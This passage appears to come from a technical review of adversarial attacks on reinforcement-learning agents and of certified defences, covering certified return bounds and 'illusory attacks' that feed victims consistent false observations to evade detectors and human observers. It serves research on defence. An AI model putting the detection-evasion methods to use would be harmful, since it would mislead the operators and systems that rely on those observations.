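Wu and colleagues bound the return by listing the actions that an attack of size ε could cause in each state, following every resulting trajectory, and taking the lowest return. This tree search works only in a deterministic environment, and the number of branches can grow very large.

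They also give two bounds that take less computation and treat the whole episode as one noisy calculation. The first is the mean return minus 0.8 · ε√H/σ times the full range of possible returns, so at ε√H = σ it is four fifths of that range below the mean. The second bounds percentiles, and at ε√H = σ it guarantees that the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the returns without an attack. Their proofs assume the perturbations are fixed in advance, but the theorem of Kumar and colleagues gives the same percentile bound for attackers who adapt.

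Wu and colleagues certified policies from nine training methods and compared the bounds with returns under PGD. For the most robust policies, the bound from the tree search often equaled the return under PGD. An exact match means that the bound can't be raised and that no stronger attack exists within that budget. Some policies had equal returns under PGD but very different certificates, so they would have been ranked as equally robust using PGD alone.

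How much ordinary return the policies lost depended on the game. Policies for Freeway tolerated noise with σ up to 1.0, while σ between 0.01 and 0.03 worked for almost all the methods in Pong. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a certificate with B = σ = 0.03 covers a total change of length 0.03 over the whole episode. The faint FGSM attack that Huang and colleagues used in 2017, at ε = 0.001, can reach a length of 0.084 in a single frame.

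### Guarantees for cautious objectives

An average return can conceal rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, instead certify the exponential utility

(1/β) · log E[exp(β · return)]

with β below 0, which is roughly the mean return minus a penalty for variance. At β = −0.1, a policy that always earns 10 has a utility of 10. A policy that earns 0 or 20 with equal probability has the same mean but a utility of only 5.7.

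Their method builds on *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which finds the lower bound on the mean directly by optimisation. They replace the set of possible attacks with a larger one that contains every distribution of episodes within a certain distance of the unattacked distribution. The lowest utility over the larger set can't be above the lowest utility under a real attack, so it is a valid lower bound, and finding it requires optimising only two numbers. Sampled episodes then give a lower bound that holds with 99 per cent confidence.

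The derivation assumes a finite episode, a Gaussian-smoothed policy that acts on the current observation, and an attacker who perturbs only the first observation. Li and colleagues justify the last assumption by noting that an early perturbation affects everything that follows, but an attacker could do more harm by waiting. However, the theorem of Kumar and colleagues limits how far any attacker can shift the probability of any outcome, whenever they act, so it appears to extend the new bounds to attacks at every step, at least for the ℓ₁ and Euclidean budgets used in the experiments.

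The benchmarks were Lunar Lander, CartPole and a machine that an operator must repair before it fails. Risk-averse training generally produced higher certified bounds than ordinary training, even when the bound was on the plain mean. On Lunar Lander, the bounds rose as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8. The reason may be the same as in the machine task, where a cautious policy repairs early, so a slightly false reading of wear seldom changes the decision, but an overcautious policy wastes money on repairs.

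Nobody knows how tight these bounds are, because Li and colleagues ran no attacks to compare them with. The largest budgets also seem too large relative to the noise. On Lunar Lander, σ was 0.05 and the budgets went up to 1. By Kumar and colleagues' formula, an outcome with a 99.9 per cent probability under noise alone is guaranteed only about a 3 per cent probability under attack when the budget is 0.25. At larger budgets, a bound depends almost entirely on the policy's worst returns under noise alone. That may be why risk-averse training, which avoids very bad returns, helped most at large budgets.

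### Which certificates apply to recurrent policies

All these experiments used policies that act on the current observation or a short stack of frames, but some of the proofs also apply to recurrent policies.

| Certificate | Limit on the attacker | Does the argument extend to recurrent policies? |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Total over the episode | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues, percentile bound | Each observation | Yes, through the theorem of Kumar and colleagues |
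| Wu and colleagues, tree search | Each observation | No |
| Li and colleagues | Total, spent on the first observation | Apparently |

Kumar and colleagues treat the policy and its environment as one system whose next output may depend on everything that has happened so far, which allows the policy to have a hidden state, as an LSTM does. The attacker may perturb each observation only once, when it arrives, and can't change what the policy has already stored. The tree search doesn't extend to such policies. False observations that cause the same action can leave different hidden states, so a single branch would have to represent many possible futures.

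The formula contains q, B and σ but no term for memory, so memory can improve the guarantee only by raising q. The smoothing noise is independent from step to step, so the running average described earlier would reduce it to a third of its size. A recurrent policy might well perform better under the same noise and therefore have a stronger certificate, but neither Kumar and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues tested one.

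Certificates for small perturbations do not cover SHIFT's realistic false frames or an opponent lying on the ground. Smoothing also doesn't help much in practice when the budget is large. Franzmeyer and colleagues report that, at a budget of 0.2 on rescaled observations, smoothing improved their victims' performance by 15 per cent on average, and ATLA improved it by 8 per cent. They conclude that victims also need to detect attacks and switch to a safe response.

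### An attack that matches what the victim expects

A victim with memory can look for sequences of observations that its environment would be unlikely to produce. Let P₀ be the probability distribution of the victim's observation and action sequences without an attack, and Pχ their distribution under attack χ. The difference between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

KL = Σₓ P₀(x) · log[P₀(x) / Pχ(x)]

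where x runs over all possible sequences. Franzmeyer and colleagues define an illusory attack as one that minimises the victim's return while keeping this divergence below a chosen limit. If the divergence is exactly 0 and the attacker still lies, the attack is a perfect illusory attack. The victim then sees every sequence exactly as often as it would without an attack, and no detector that uses only those sequences can do better than guessing.

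Their smallest example is a one-step game with two starting states, here called A and B.

| True state | Probability | Ordinary attack reports | Perfect illusory attack reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | B | B |
| B | 2/3 | A | A or B, with equal probability |

Under the ordinary attack, the victim receives the report A two thirds of the time instead of one third. Over ten games, this typically multiplies the odds that an attack is under way by about ten. Under the illusory attack, A appears in 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 of games, the same as without an attack. To avoid detection, the attacker must tell the truth in a third of all games, so it does less damage. The victim earns 1 without an attack, 0 under the ordinary attack and 1/6 under the illusory one.

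These returns fit a reward of 2 for the right action in A, 0.5 for the right action in B and nothing for a wrong action. With those rewards, the victim could follow any of three rules:

| Rule | Return without an attack | Return under the illusory attack |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the report | 1 | 1/6 |
| Always act as if in A | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Act on the opposite of the report | 0 | 5/6 |

So the reports remain useful even when the victim's estimated probability of an attack is 100 per cent. The victim should accept them when that estimate is below 40 per cent, ignore them between 40 and 80 per cent, and reverse them above 80 per cent. But the reports can't change the estimate, however many games the victim stores in memory.

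### What the attacker has to give up

In a longer task, each false observation must follow plausibly from the previous one and from the victim's last action. Franzmeyer and colleagues achieved this by running an imaginary copy of the task. At the start, the attacker shows the victim a mirror image of the true state. In a pole-balancing task, for example, if the real pole leans slightly left, the victim sees it lean slightly right. The attacker then feeds the victim's actions into the imaginary copy and shows the victim the result. The victim balances the imaginary pole while the real one falls over.

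The mirror-image attack works because the starting states in these tasks are symmetrical, so a mirrored start is as common as a real one. The attacker also has to know how the environment behaves and replace observations completely from the first step. The environment must have some randomness, because if a game always begins the same way and has no random events, the victim can predict every observation and detect any change.

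Franzmeyer and colleagues also trained attackers that may deviate from the expected distribution up to a small limit. These attackers are penalised for observations that don't follow from earlier ones, and the penalty grows whenever the deviation exceeds the limit. The victims had a detector, trained on unattacked episodes, that accumulates evidence over an episode and raises a false alarm in about 3 per cent of unattacked episodes. The table gives mean returns, with detection rates in brackets. The first two attacks had a budget of 0.2, and the perfect attack had a budget of 1.

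| Task | No attack | Ordinary learned attack | Trained illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 9 (100%) | 11 (4%) | 30 (3%) |
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (4%) | −1,205 (3%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (3%) |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 (96%) | −261 (2%) | 679 (3%) |

On CartPole, the attacker gave up almost nothing to avoid detection. On Hopper, the perfect attack left the victim with about 70 per cent of its ordinary return, so the attacker's need to stay consistent protected the victim even though the victim never detected the attack.

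The evidence is weaker for the trained illusory attacks than for the perfect ones, because Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted the permitted deviation to this detector's sensitivity, and a different detector might have caught the attacks. In HalfCheetah, the detector flagged 3.1 per cent of the ordinary episodes but none of the attacked ones, so the false observations were apparently more regular than real ones. A detector that also looked for excessive regularity might have flagged the attacks.

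People did no better than the detector in a small study. Ten graduate students first watched an ordinary video of Pendulum and of CartPole. They then watched 42 short clips and judged whether each showed the same system as the introductory video.

| Clips | Judged to show a different system |
|---|---|
| No attack | 34% |
| Ordinary learned attack | 81% |
| Gradient attack (CartPole only) | 83% |
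| Illusory attack | 32% |

The difference between 34 and 32 per cent is not statistically significant, but ten participants were too few to reveal a modest difference. The CartPole clips lasted only ten frames, and participants doubted a third of the clips without an attack. The study shows that illusory attacks are much harder to spot than ordinary ones, but it doesn't show that a trained operator watching for longer would miss them.

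### What this means for defences that use history

A perfect illusory attack removes the patterns that, according to Kaplowitz and colleagues, an agent with memory can exploit. A detector therefore cannot find the attack in the observations, and a policy that infers the true state from its history will instead track the state of the imaginary game.

Memory is still useful, because a victim that uses it to check for consistency forces the attacker to choose between being caught and doing less damage. The exact value for Freeway with memory on both sides also still holds, because it applies to every permitted attack, including illusory ones.

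An illusory attack is undetectable only in the observations that the attacker controls. Suppose the victim in the one-step game has a second sensor that the attacker can't alter and that identifies the true state 60 per cent of the time. Without an attack, the two sensors agree in 60 per cent of games. Under the perfect illusory attack, the main sensor's report is false in two thirds of games, and agreement drops to 47 per cent. About 150 independent games would be enough to distinguish these rates with a 5 per cent risk of error in either direction. If the second sensor were right 90 per cent of the time, a handful would be enough.

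A victim could also detect the attack from its rewards, since one that normally averages 1 would soon notice an average of 1/6. Franzmeyer and colleagues exclude this by assuming that the victim has no independent reward signal once it is in use. They reason that any reward it calculates from false observations will also be false. Even if the environment does reveal the outcome, it may do so only after a crash.

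Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore call for better detectors, policies that use a detector's output, and hardware that makes observations difficult to falsify. Detection helps only if the victim can then act safely. Their experiments scored a detected attack as a complete failure for the attacker, which is reasonable for a robot that can stop and wait but overstates the benefit of detection for an aircraft that has to land using the same instruments.
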